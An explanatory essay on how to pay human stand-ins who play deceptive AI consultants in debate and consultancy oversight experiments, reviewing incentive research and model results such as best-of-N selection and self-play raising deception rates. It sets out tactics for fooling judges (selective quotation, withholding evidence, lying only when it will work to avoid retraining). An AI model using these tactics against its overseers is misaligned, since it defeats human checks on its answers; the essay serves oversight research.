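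Stand-ins who dislike outright lies can still do a lot with this second kind of deception. The consultant who defended the wrong answer about "The Cool War" relied on a real quotation and left out the passages about the framing and the invoice. This gets harder when the judge asks a direct question, such as whether the Cubans ever complain of being framed. The most effective answer may be a flat "no", but a person with some remaining aversion to lying may dodge the question, which a good judge will notice. A model without that aversion would have no reason to dodge. If this is right, lying aversion lowers the deception rate most in protocols where judges can ask questions, and very little in the one-turn study of 2022, where they could not.

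Lying also takes effort even when it is permitted. Several groups, including Debey and colleagues (2014), have found that people tend to think of the honest answer first even when they are told to lie. This may slow down a face-to-face liar, but it matters less to someone with several minutes to write a reply.

The oversight experiments did not measure any of this, but their transcripts could give a rough idea. Researchers could count how often dishonest consultants plainly contradicted the story, rather than leaving things out or quoting selectively, and see whether the count rises with pay or practice. The dice results suggest that practice would have the larger effect, since students lied more on their second visit but did not lie more for triple the money.

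### Staying one step ahead of the judge

Some of the senders Gneezy counted as honest may have been trying to deceive. The economist Matthias Sutter pointed out that a sender who expects the receiver to disbelieve the message can deceive by telling the truth. This takes one more step of reasoning than an ordinary lie, because the sender has to consider what the receiver thinks of them.

Game theorists study such steps with games like the one in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014). Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens, and if they tie, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the other player says 20. Someone who expects the other to say 20 says 19, someone who expects 19 says 18, and so on down to 11. Each answer after 20 is the best reply to the one before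 it, and the number of replies a person works through is their depth of reasoning.

Alaoui and Penta treat depth as something people buy with mental effort. If v(k) is the value of the k-th step and c(k) is its cost, a person keeps going while v(k) is at least as large as c(k), and stops at the first depth k for which

c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

Higher stakes raise v, so they can add steps. But a person does not always use every step they are capable of. A player who could manage five steps, but expects the other player to stop after one, does best by playing two. In the simplest version of the theory,

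steps used = the smaller of (own limit) and (steps expected of the other player + 1).

They tested this with 120 students in Barcelona, raising the reward for undercutting the other player from 20 tokens (1 euro) to 80 (4 euros). The students played as if they had reasoned further when the reward was higher, and also when they faced an opponent they thought was more sophisticated, such as a science student rather than a humanities student.

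The second half of the formula matters more for oversight experiments. If a stand-in believes that the judge takes quotations at face value, a larger bonus gives them no reason to prepare for a suspicious judge. Telling the stand-in how judges reach their verdicts could improve the lies more than a larger bonus would.

A larger experiment, reported in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2020), varied the stakes much more. In it, 1,714 people in the United States each played one of two games online, once. A player's choice, together with another person's, set the player's chance of winning a prize of either $2.50 or $22. Losers got $2, so the amount at stake was either 50 cents or $20, a forty-fold difference.

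In the harder game, the chances of winning the prize were as follows.

| Player's choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Other picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

D is a mistake, because C is better whatever the other person does. C is best against someone who picks at random, B is best against someone who picks C, and A is best against someone who picks B. If both players follow this reasoning to the end, both choose A. The easier game has different numbers, and players need one less step of reasoning to reach A.

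The next table gives the choices people made when the other player's prize was always $2.50, so that only their own stakes varied.

| Share of players choosing | Easier game, $2.50 prize | Easier game, $22 prize | Harder game, $2.50 prize | Harder game, $22 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 32% | 43% |
| C | 17% | 9% | 43% | 37% |
| D | 11% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
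| Average time to decide | 66 seconds | 82 seconds | 55 seconds | 94 seconds |

Players thought for longer when more money was at stake, and made fewer outright mistakes in both games. In the easier game, many more of them reached A. In the harder game, the extra money moved people from C and D to B, but not to A. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that complexity limits what people gain from thinking harder.

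But players in the harder game were right to stop at B. Against the choices the low-paid opponents made, B won the prize about 48 percent of the time and A won it 34 percent. A took the most reasoning, but it made sense only against a cleverer opponent than most players had.

By the same calculation, the higher prize improved players' results only slightly. With forty times as much at stake, the average player's chance of winning rose from about 44 to 48 percent in the easier game and from about 39 to 41 percent in the harder one. Someone who always made the best choice against those opponents would have won about 55 percent of the time in the easier game and 48 percent in the harder one. Players competing for the higher prize therefore still fell about seven points short in each game, even though they had only four options to choose from.

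A consultant also needs to think one step ahead of the judge, but can lose by thinking further ahead than that. For example, volunteering an awkward passage to seem candid may win over a judge who suspects the consultant is hiding something, but it gives a trusting judge a new reason for doubt. A well-paid consultant who has thought hard about an imaginary, very shrewd judge could therefore do worse than a lazy one who just quotes the most helpful line. The New York debaters had some practice against real judges, which reduces this risk.

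Researchers should also keep the judge's pay fixed while they vary the deceiver's. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found that opponents with more at stake were harder to predict, so raising everyone's pay could make judges harder to fool while also making deceivers try harder. Their results may not carry over to oversight, because these were one-shot games with no feedback, and people spent about a minute on them. A stand-in works on a story for much longer and can learn from verdicts.

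### Are keen liars easier to catch?

Psychologists have long suspected that people who badly want to be believed give themselves away. DePaulo and colleagues tested this idea in *Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis that pooled 1,338 estimates from earlier studies, covering 158 possible signs of lying. Most of the signs had little or no link to lying. But on average, liars were more tense and slightly less forthcoming than people telling the truth, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer of the small imperfections of ordinary accounts.

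The signs of lying were stronger when the liars were motivated to succeed. For example, motivated liars spoke at a noticeably higher pitch than people telling the truth, while unmotivated liars did not. The signs were clearest when the motive was identity rather than money, as when people believe that lying well shows intelligence or social skill. If the same holds in the oversight experiments, the students' leaderboards would have exposed liars more than the freelancers' bonuses did.

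A sign of lying helps only if someone notices it. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006) combined 206 studies in which nearly 25,000 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the truths, so they leaned towards belief. Speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive to them, even when they were telling the truth, so the effect might largely cancel out in a debate between two equally motivated people.

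Later work casts doubt on how much motivation exposes liars overall. In a meta-analysis of 26,866 messages from 9,380 people, Hartwig and Bond found that a statistical formula combining several signs could pick out the lies nearly 70 percent of the time, and that the liar's motivation made little difference. Motivation may strengthen single signs, such as pitch, without making lies much easier to detect from all the signs together.

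An earlier meta-analysis, *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people rarely rely on the wrong signs. They detect lies poorly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike, and the best remedy is to make the two behave more differently. An oversight protocol is meant to do this when it lets the judge ask for quotations from a part of the story that the consultant has avoided, since an honest consultant can supply them easily while a dishonest one has to find an excuse.

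Very little of the evidence on motivated liars carries over to written arguments. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* describes Ekman and Friesen's theory that deception shows most in the legs and feet, because people take more care to control their faces. A judge reading an argument about a science fiction story can't see the writer's body or hear their voice rise in pitch. The writer can also delete a clumsy sentence before the judge sees it. Some verbal signs, such as holding back information or telling a less convincing story, could survive in writing, but a motivated writer has time to fix them.

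Hancock, Woodworth and Goorha (2010) directly compared lying face to face with lying by typing. They had pairs of students talk one way or the other, and told some of them that lying well was an important skill. Motivated liars who typed were the hardest to catch. This is a single study of short conversations, but its result fits the explanation that motivation makes liars give themselves away through their bodies and voices, which writing hides.

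The judges' task also differs. The people in Bond and DePaulo's review usually had to decide whether a stranger was sincere, with nothing to check the claims against. The New York judges could question the consultant and rely on verified quotations. They judged whether an answer fitted the evidence, so a nervous consultant with good evidence could still win. If higher pay makes written deception less convincing, the likely reason is bad strategy or poor concentration rather than visible nerves.

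### Why the deception rate may not climb with pay

Raising the bonus until the deception rate stops rising may not reveal the highest rate people can reach. It would if higher pay always raised the rate until they could do no better, but the evidence on willingness, strategy and believability gives several reasons to expect a less regular curve.

To see how, divide the dishonest consultancies into those in which the stand-in goes all out to deceive and those in which the stand-in holds back, whether from distaste or from boredom. Let a(w) be the share of all-out attempts at pay w, s(w) their success rate, and r the success rate of the others. Then

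d(w) = a(w) × s(w) + (1 − a(w)) × r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of attempts are all-out and 45 percent of those succeed, while 20 percent of the rest succeed. The deception rate is 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 40 percent. The researchers then double the bonus. All-out attempts rise to 90 percent, but their success rate falls to 42 percent, because the newly keen stand-ins are less skilled and some of those who were already trying hard overthink how the judge will react. The deception rate is now 0.90 × 0.42 + 0.10 × 0.20, which is still about 40 percent. An experimenter who saw only the two totals might conclude that people had reached their limit, although better training could have raised the success rate of all-out attempts considerably.

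Very high pay could even make people perform worse. Gneezy suggests that people sometimes choke when the stakes are high either because they monitor a practised skill so closely that it stops being automatic, or because they become too agitated to concentrate. Nobody has shown that this happens to people writing deceptive arguments, who have time to calm down, and the bonuses in these experiments were far too small to test it.

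A plateau is therefore weak evidence for the effort premise, d(w) = d(max). A rise in the deception rate is easier to interpret, because it shows that people were not performing as well as they could when they earned less.

The curve may be uneven, so the best-paid group won't necessarily be the most deceptive, and researchers should look for the highest rate wherever it occurs. They also need to allow for luck. Suppose they try five levels of pay with 50 dishonest consultancies at each, and the true rate is 40 percent whatever the pay. The highest of the five measured rates will still average about 48 percent by chance alone. Researchers would have to test the winning level of pay again with new consultancies before concluding that people can really achieve the rate they measured.

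## How should a deceiver be paid so that the best lie pays best?

Suppose a dishonest consultant can choose between a lie that fools four judges in ten and one that fools five in ten. Researchers who want to measure how often people can deceive a judge need the consultant to use the second lie, so they have to pay more for it. A payment scheme is incentive-compatible if participants earn the most by doing what the experimenter wants to measure.

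For a hired deceiver, let P(x) be the chance that lie x wins the verdict, B(x) the pay the deceiver can expect from it, and c(x) the value of the time and trouble it takes to find. The researchers want the lie with the highest P(x), but the deceiver will choose the one with the highest

B(x) − c(x).

*Incentives*, a handbook chapter by Cox and Sadiraj on paying participants, describes the same gap between what people would choose if effort were no burden and what they actually choose. One remedy it discusses is larger payments. These help if B ranks the lies in the same order as P, as it did for the one-turn writers of 2022, whose bonuses were too small. If B ranks the lies in a different order, larger payments only strengthen the deceiver's reason to pick the wrong one.

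### A safe lie and a risky one

The payment formula determines whether a safe lie or a risky one earns more. For example, a safe lie might always lead the judge to assign the wrong answer a probability of 30 percent. A risky lie might raise that probability to 80 percent four times in ten, but leave it at 2 percent the other six times because the judge sees through it. The risky lie would then win 40 percent of verdicts and the safe lie none.

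| Payment | Safe lie | Risky lie |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (base 2) of the judge's final probability | −1.7 points | −3.5 points |
| $10 times the judge's final probability | $3.00 | $3.32 |
| $10 if the judge picks the wrong answer | $0 | $4.00 |
| $10 for a win, and a $10 fine if the judge ends below 5 percent | $0 | −$2.00 |

The 2023 experiment scored debaters with a logarithmic formula, which strongly favours the safe lie. To overcome that advantage, the risky lie would have to succeed 73 percent of the time, or the judge would have to give it a probability of at least 16 percent whenever it failed. The formula suits judges, who report their own beliefs, better than debaters, who try to change someone else's.

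The right formula depends on which deceptive AI the person stands in for. If training rewards a system whenever the judge picks its answer, a win-or-lose bonus is the closest match. If training rewards it in proportion to human ratings, the formula in the second row is closer. A system that expects its developers to retrain it after an obvious lie has reason to be careful, and the fine gives the person a similar reason. In this example, any fine above two thirds of the bonus makes the safe lie the better choice.

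A careful system might also tell the truth on most questions and wait for one where a lie is likely to work. To study that, researchers would have to let the stand-in decide when to lie. But if the aim is an upper bound on the share of wrong verdicts, they should pay the stand-in for wrong verdicts.

### Prizes and bounties

A win-or-lose bonus is a piece rate, and it rewards every success equally. The other common schemes reward different things.

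| Scheme | What earns the most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Many wins | Costly if it is to pay for a long search |
| Leaderboard of average scores | A good average without disasters | Favours safe lies if the score is logarithmic |
| Tournament prize | Doing better than the others | Little incentive when rivals are unequal |
| Bounty | One lie that works reliably | Most people who search earn nothing |

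The standard theory of tournaments comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, who wanted to explain why company presidents earn so much more than vice-presidents. In their model, a worker's output is μ + ε, where μ depends on the worker's investment in skill and ε is luck. Reaching μ costs C(μ), and each further unit costs C′(μ). Under a piece rate r, the worker stops when

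r = C′(μ).

In a tournament between two equal workers, the winner gets W₁ and the loser W₂, whatever the margin. Each worker then stops when

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ),

where g(0) measures how likely the two are to be nearly tied on luck. Only the gap between the prizes affects how hard people work. More luck makes g(0) smaller, so the gap has to be wider to produce the same effort. With the right prizes, workers who don't mind risk will put in exactly as much as they would under a piece rate.

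Suppose two consultants each defend 50 wrong answers and expect to win 20 verdicts, and whoever wins more gets $100. One extra verdict raises a consultant's chance of the prize by about 8 percentage points, so it is worth about $8. A piece rate of $8 would reward an extra verdict equally, but it would cost about $320 in total because it also pays for the verdicts they would have won anyway.

This saving depends on the consultants being evenly matched. If one expects 20 wins and the other 30, an extra verdict is worth only about $1 to either of them. Lazear and Rosen point out that a fixed standard can replace the rival. For instance, anyone who wins at least 21 of the 50 could get $100. A fixed standard would also suit training better, because the 2023 student debaters traded advice in their feedback meetings, and people competing for a single prize would have good reason to keep their best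 tricks to themselves.

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants chose their "effort" as a number from a table, and higher numbers cost more. In the tournaments, the experimenters added a random amount to each number and gave the prize to the higher total. Average effort was similar under tournaments and piece rates, but effort varied more in tournaments. However, as Gneezy notes, real effort also depends on interest and fatigue, which such tables leave out.

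Lazear and Rosen assume that workers can't choose how much risk to take, but a liar can. A leaderboard of average scores gives the leader a reason to tell safe lies and someone far behind a reason to gamble. Counting verdicts instead removes most of this problem. Each lie either wins or loses, so leaders and stragglers both do best with the lie that is more likely to win. A straggler could still gamble by using one untested trick on every question, but researchers might welcome that because they want to know whether the trick works.

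A bounty pays only for a discovery, such as a kind of lie that reliably beats the protocol. It can justify a much longer search than a piece rate can. Forty hours of work at $21 an hour is worth $840, so if a search that long has a 10 percent chance of success, the bounty must be at least $8,400. Few freelancers could afford to work 40 hours for a one-in-ten chance of being paid, so researchers would probably have to pay a wage as well.

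They would also need to test each entry on new judges and new questions, because a lie that worked three times may have worked by luck. If the rule requires 30 wins out of 50, a lie that works 40 percent of the time will pass about three times in a thousand.

### Paying people to find something new

A piece rate gives people no reason to look for a new lie when an old one still works, and ten consultants might all find the same trick. One response is to pay extra for new lies.

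In a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, Walter (2026) reports two experiments on this idea, carried out with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet. They hired 1,075 people online to act as red-teamers, testers who try to make an AI model misbehave. Each participant tried, in three chats, to get a small, lightly guarded model to produce harassing text. Software gave every output two scores from 0 to 1, one for harassment and one for novelty, meaning how much it differed from what others in the same group had already found.

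The control group's bonus depended on the harassment score alone. The treatment group saw both the harassment score and a novelty score, and its bonus depended on the product of the two. Multiplying by novelty could lower the treatment group's pay, so a second experiment used a novelty factor from 1 to 2, which could raise pay but not lower it. In both experiments, only the best-paid output in each chat counted towards the bonus.

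| Average score | Lower pay: control | Lower pay: novelty bonus | Higher pay: control | Higher pay: novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Participants who earned more for novelty did not find anything more novel, and they did worse at the main task. Lower effort doesn't seem to explain this, because in the higher-pay version the novelty group still did worse even though the two groups sent nearly the same number of messages per chat (9.5 and 9.7). Walter suggests that participants could not attend to two goals at once, and that a novelty score gives no guidance on where to look next.

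The evidence that the bonus backfired is moderate. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and in two-sided tests the difference in the combined score had p-values of 0.05 and 0.07. The drop in harassment was clearer, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016. The treatment group also saw an extra number on the screen, which may have distracted people as much as the bonus did.

The novelty bonus looked better among harmful outputs. Above most of the harassment thresholds Walter tried, the treatment group's outputs were more novel than the control group's. Walter therefore recommends rewarding novelty only in outputs that meet a minimum standard of quality. For deceivers, this would mean paying for verdicts first, and adding a bonus for a new kind of lie only after it has fooled several judges.

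The better-performing half of participants produced nearly all the useful outputs, with or without the novelty bonus. Walter concludes that choosing skilled people matters more than how the bonus is designed.

### Paying the judge

The deception rate also depends on how researchers pay the judges. In their 2022 two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues had judges answer on a seven-position slider and changed the payments partway through.

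| Judge's answer | First schedule | Second schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Right, fully confident | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Right, moderately confident | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Right, slightly confident | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstained | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Wrong, fully confident | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

Under the first schedule, a judge whose chance of being right is p can expect 0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) dollars from a slightly confident answer. This beats the 15 cents for abstaining once p is above 57 percent. Under the second schedule the threshold is 71 percent. (Parrish and colleagues give 60 and 75 percent, because they compared strategies in steps of five points.)

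The researchers changed the payments because judges were more confident than the payments should have made them. In a survey, several judges said they disliked looking indecisive, or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then raised the threshold, told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. Abstentions rose from 7 or 8 percent of verdicts to between 20 and 26 percent. Because the researchers changed the payments and instructions at the same time, we can't tell which made the difference.

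Writers with wrong answers also got their bonus when the judge abstained, so an argument that merely confused the judge paid as well as one that deceived, and the feedback did not distinguish the two. The harm was probably small, because the bonuses were based on a pilot run before the researchers encouraged abstention. If the bonuses had been based on the later judges' decisions, writers could have collected one on roughly a quarter of their wrong answers without deceiving anyone.

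Even a scheme with the right mathematics can fail because of how people respond to it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, ran the experiment in which people misreported probabilities they already knew. The probability in question was the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red and not blue. If participants reported q, their chance of winning $8 was

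1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue.

When the true chance of red is 80 percent, a participant who reports it honestly has an 84 percent chance of winning. Reporting 70 percent instead lowers that chance by only one percentage point, to 83 percent. If the urn turns out to be blue, though, the lie raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 percent, which many people seem to find reassuring. One participant kept reporting 50 percent, explaining that it guaranteed a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

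With these numbers on the screen, 41.5 percent of reports were false. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced this to 32.5 percent, and leaving out the numbers reduced it to 21.7 percent.

Danz and colleagues propose two tests for any such scheme. Knowing the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people shown only the gambles should choose the theoretically best one. This rule failed both tests. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs all have this problem.

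The New York debate software of 2023 also showed judges the score they would get under either answer. Under its formula, a judge who was 80 percent sure but reported 70 percent would lose about 0.04 points on average, less than the 0.05 points deducted for another round. Judges could have shifted their reports towards 50 percent in the same way, but Michael and colleagues found that the most confident judges were too confident.

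Researchers could give deceivers the second test before an experiment begins, describing the safe and the risky lie as plain gambles with their payments and asking each person which one they would take. If many choose the safe lie under a win-or-lose bonus, the researchers need to explain the scheme better, and raising the bonus may not help.

### When the best-paid move is to ask a chatbot

The freelance writers in 2022 had to come up with their own arguments for the wrong answer, but a writer doing the same job today could paste the story into a chatbot and ask for one.

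The old pay scheme would make using a chatbot very tempting. One-turn writers had a little under three minutes for each argument. Saving two and a half of those minutes with a chatbot would be worth about 88 cents to the writer at $21 an hour. An argument for a wrong answer earned an average bonus of 68 cents, so the writer would come out ahead even if the chatbot's lie fooled nobody, as long as the client didn't notice the chatbot use.

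A larger bonus solves this only if the writer's lies fool more judges than the chatbot's. At ten times the bonus, a writer whose own lies fool 27 percent of judges would lose money by using a chatbot whose lies fool fewer than about 23 percent. But if the chatbot's lies fool more judges, a larger bonus gives the writer another reason to use it. The scheme might still reward the best lie available, but the results would no longer show how well people can lie.

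They wouldn't show what a model can do either, because the researchers wouldn't know which model each person used or what they asked it. Some models might refuse to lie, or lie less well than they could. If better-paid people use chatbots more often, the deception rate could rise with pay even though nobody thinks harder.

How common this is will differ between a freelance site and a university debating society, and will change as models improve, so researchers have to measure it among their own participants. They could have people work in a supervised room on computers without internet access. For remote work, software can record typing and pasting, although it won't catch someone who copies out an answer from a phone. Researchers could also openly give a separate group a chatbot, keep the logs, and compare that group with the supervised one to see how much the chatbot helps.

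### A test with several levels of pay

No experiment has yet varied what deceivers earn while keeping the rest of an oversight protocol the same. Consultancy is the best place to start, because in a debate the honest side's effort would affect the result too. The test could run as follows:

1. Tell every consultant which answer is right, so that nobody has to guess whether they are lying.
2. Give everyone the same hourly wage and, at random, one of four bonuses for each judge they mislead.
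3. Let everyone practise first, with feedback from real judges.
4. Record the time spent, the passages opened and the changes made to each draft.
5. Keep the judges' pay fixed, and don't tell them which bonus the consultant is on.

The marginal incentive determines how large the bonuses need to be. Suppose again that a consultant's time is worth $21 an hour and that extra work makes a lie 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. With one judge per lie, a bonus of $17.50 is just enough to pay for five more minutes of work, and $210 is enough to pay for an hour. Reasonable bonus levels might be $0, $5, $20 and $210.

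These bonuses would cost less than half as much as the wages. With 390 dishonest consultancies at each level and a deception rate of 40 percent, the bonuses would come to about $37,000. The experiment would also need as many honest consultancies, so that judges can't assume they are hearing a lie. If each session takes an hour of the consultant's time and half an hour of the judge's, wages at the same rate would come to about $98,000.

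Each consultant should stay at one level of pay. A consultant who works at several levels might save their energy for the $210 questions, which would exaggerate the effect of money. But with fixed pay levels, one gifted liar can distort the results for a whole pay group, so the researchers need many consultants, each doing only a few sessions.

Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer than honest ones. Researchers could compare how long each person spends arguing for wrong answers and for right ones, and see whether the gap widens with pay. The 2023 software also let debaters see the judge's probabilities after every turn, which would make practice much more useful than learning only the final verdict.

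Practice may determine whether money has any effect. Cox and Sadiraj warn that higher pay won't help people who wrongly believe they understand a task, but a chance to learn might. They describe an experiment by Rapoport and colleagues in which three players took turns choosing whether to end a game and collect money or let the sums grow. If everyone reasons ahead, the first player ends the game immediately. People played 60 times, for at most $25.60 in one version and $2,560 in the other. In the last 15 games, the first player ended the game immediately 2.6 percent of the time at the lower stakes and 72 percent at the higher ones.

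By contrast, offering people in Nairobi a month's pay barely improved their reasoning. The tasks differed, but the amount of practice may also have mattered. The deception test should therefore give some consultants a short briefing and others several days of practice, at both the lowest and the highest pay.

If the deception rate rises all the way to the top bonus, the older results understate what people can do. If it seems to level off, the researchers first have to rule out chance. With 390 consultancies at each level, the margin of error on the difference between two levels is about 7 percentage points, so the rate could look flat even if it really rose from 40 to 46 percent. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,050 dishonest consultancies at each level.

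Even a well-measured plateau would apply only to the people tested, with the practice and time they had. The OpenAI team took more than a year to find the obfuscated argument, and a bonus for each verdict won in an afternoon would not have produced it. A bounty left open for months would better test whether such lies exist, and it could run alongside the experiment.

A plateau also would not support the ability premise, that people at their best deceive at least as often as a model would. A model could draft thousands of lies for one question and test them all on a simulated judge before speaking to the real one. A person could not do this, however much they were paid.

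## How did results change when models wrote the arguments?

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the 2023 New York University study, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 and in 80 percent of 76 consultancies. In most later experiments, debate has beaten consultancy, and models have become much better at defending wrong answers. Some of that improvement came from newer models and some from researchers working harder to get convincing lies from them, so a weak lie from a model is as hard to interpret as one from a badly paid person.

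### A liar that helped the judge

In consultancy, judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can tell from a clumsy lie which side the consultant is on, whereas an honest consultant who argues poorly leaves them in doubt.

GPT-4 also made poor use of the story. The rules allowed 500 characters of quotation per round, but GPT-4 consultants used only 169 for new material, compared with 402 for human consultants. About a quarter of the text GPT-4 consultants quoted was repeated. Judges complained that they could not get new quotations from GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated GPT-4 debaters 1.6 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

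Michael and colleagues considered that GPT-4's 13 percent deception rate might be due to honesty training, a weak prompt, or a lack of skill at deception. If GPT-4 was not yet a skilled deceiver, the figure was accurate but would go out of date with the next model, whereas if the prompt was at fault, the figure was too low even for GPT-4. The experiment could not distinguish between these two explanations because it tested only one model and little work went into the prompt.

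### Sixteen drafts in place of a bonus

The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, try harder. They used the same kind of science fiction stories and hid them from the judges. Before each turn, their software did the following:

1. The debater wrote 16 versions of its argument.
2. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, read each version next to a stock reply from the opponent.
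3. The software kept the version that made this copy most likely to choose the debater's answer.

This is called best-of-N sampling, here with N equal to 16. It prolongs the search for a better argument, as a bonus is supposed to do for a person. If one draft in 20 contains a very effective lie, the chance of getting at least one such lie rises from 5 percent with a single draft to 56 percent with 16. The freelance writers of 2022 had almost no financial reason to write even a second draft.

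Human judges were right in 88 percent of debates, 78 percent of consultancies, and 60 percent of cases where they saw only the question and the two answers. For model judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent. The human judges were 21 trained annotators, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The advantage of debate was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions themselves (p = 0.048).

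Khan and colleagues also read every session that ended in a wrong verdict, which allows a rough estimate of the deception rate. Judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies, and 74 percent of those errors happened because a dishonest consultant withheld key evidence. If half of the consultants were dishonest, they deceived the judge between 33 and 44 percent of the time. That is close to the 40 percent that people achieved in 2023 and about three times GPT-4's rate. The comparison is only approximate because the judges and rules were different.

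It is less clear how much of this came from the 16 drafts. With model judges, debate became more accurate as the number of drafts grew, while consultancy became less accurate. Consultants with wrong answers gained the most from selection, presumably because their training had prepared them better to defend right answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

The evidence from human judges is thinner. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as the New York team, without selecting among drafts, and debate already outperformed consultancy. So something else in their set-up, such as the prompts, the fixed number of rounds or the judges, must have mattered too. The choice of model also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of drafts did, just as selecting talented people seems to matter more than raising their bonus.

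The choice among the 16 drafts also reflected a model's preferences rather than a person's. Model judges rated two of the weaker models very differently, but the two did about equally well with human judges, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive. If people had picked the best draft, the deception rate might have been higher.

### Conceding the argument

When Khan and colleagues assigned models the wrong answer, the models often conceded, and no amount of selection fully prevented this. One small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt led it to concede on an additional 3 percent of questions. Models were also more likely to concede when told that their answer was wrong or that they should use deceptive strategies, so Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same instructions.

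The choice of questions also helped, because a long story contains enough material to build a case for a tempting wrong answer. It is much harder to construct a persuasive proof of something false on ordinary exam questions, and rewriting the prompt did not stop the models from conceding on those.

When debaters concede, the judge's accuracy overstates how well the protocol works, so Khan and colleagues advise researchers to tune debaters for their win rate on both sides of the question, never for the judge's accuracy.

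### Other tasks, and answers the model would have chosen

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison beyond stories to nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of varying strength judged. Accuracy depended heavily on the task and the judge, but it was higher with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks.

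That result is weaker than it sounds because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A harder test is to compare debate with a judge answering the question alone. Debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, it gave little or no advantage to judges weaker than the debaters.

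Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four drafts raised the debaters' ratings against one another but did not clearly change the judge's accuracy. They tested this only in debate, where selection improves both sides, so the result does not show whether selection would have made a lone consultant more deceptive.

They also looked at what happens when a model defends the answer it would have chosen anyway. With one expert, this is called open consultancy. In their version of open debate, one debater defends its preferred answer and the other must oppose it. For both, they reused the existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was right on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 percent of the text-only questions without one, and 71 percent of the questions with images.

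In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions with a hidden text, a judge who always believed the consultant would still have been right 88 percent of the time. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

Consultants also misled judges more often when they had chosen a wrong answer themselves than when researchers had assigned them one. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. The model may also have argued better for an answer it would have given itself, but their data cannot separate the two explanations.

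### Training a model to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debating model itself, which prompting and selection leave unchanged. They first had a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, imitate transcripts of earlier debates, including the students' 2023 debates. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, the debate continued from both, and the training favoured whichever speech left the judge more confident in the model's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. They trained a consultant in a similar way, but with no opponent.

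Across the stages of training, the judge was right in 77 percent of debates and 68 percent of consultancies. Training the debaters raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training the consultants had no visible effect on accuracy, but this hides a large increase in deception. Let A be the judge's accuracy in consultancy and W the share of all consultancies in which the judge sides with the consultant. If half of the consultants are dishonest, the deception rate is

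d = W + 0.5 − A.

The judge sided with the consultant 36 percent of the time before the self-play stage and about 50 percent afterwards. The deception rate rose from about 18 to about 32 percent, but honest consultants became more convincing by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at around 68 percent.

An untrained model judge can be gullible. Arnesen and colleagues note that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants over 90 percent of the time. If the 54 percent accuracy comes from the same sessions, the same formula gives a deception rate of at least 86 percent, about twice what similar consultants achieved with human judges.

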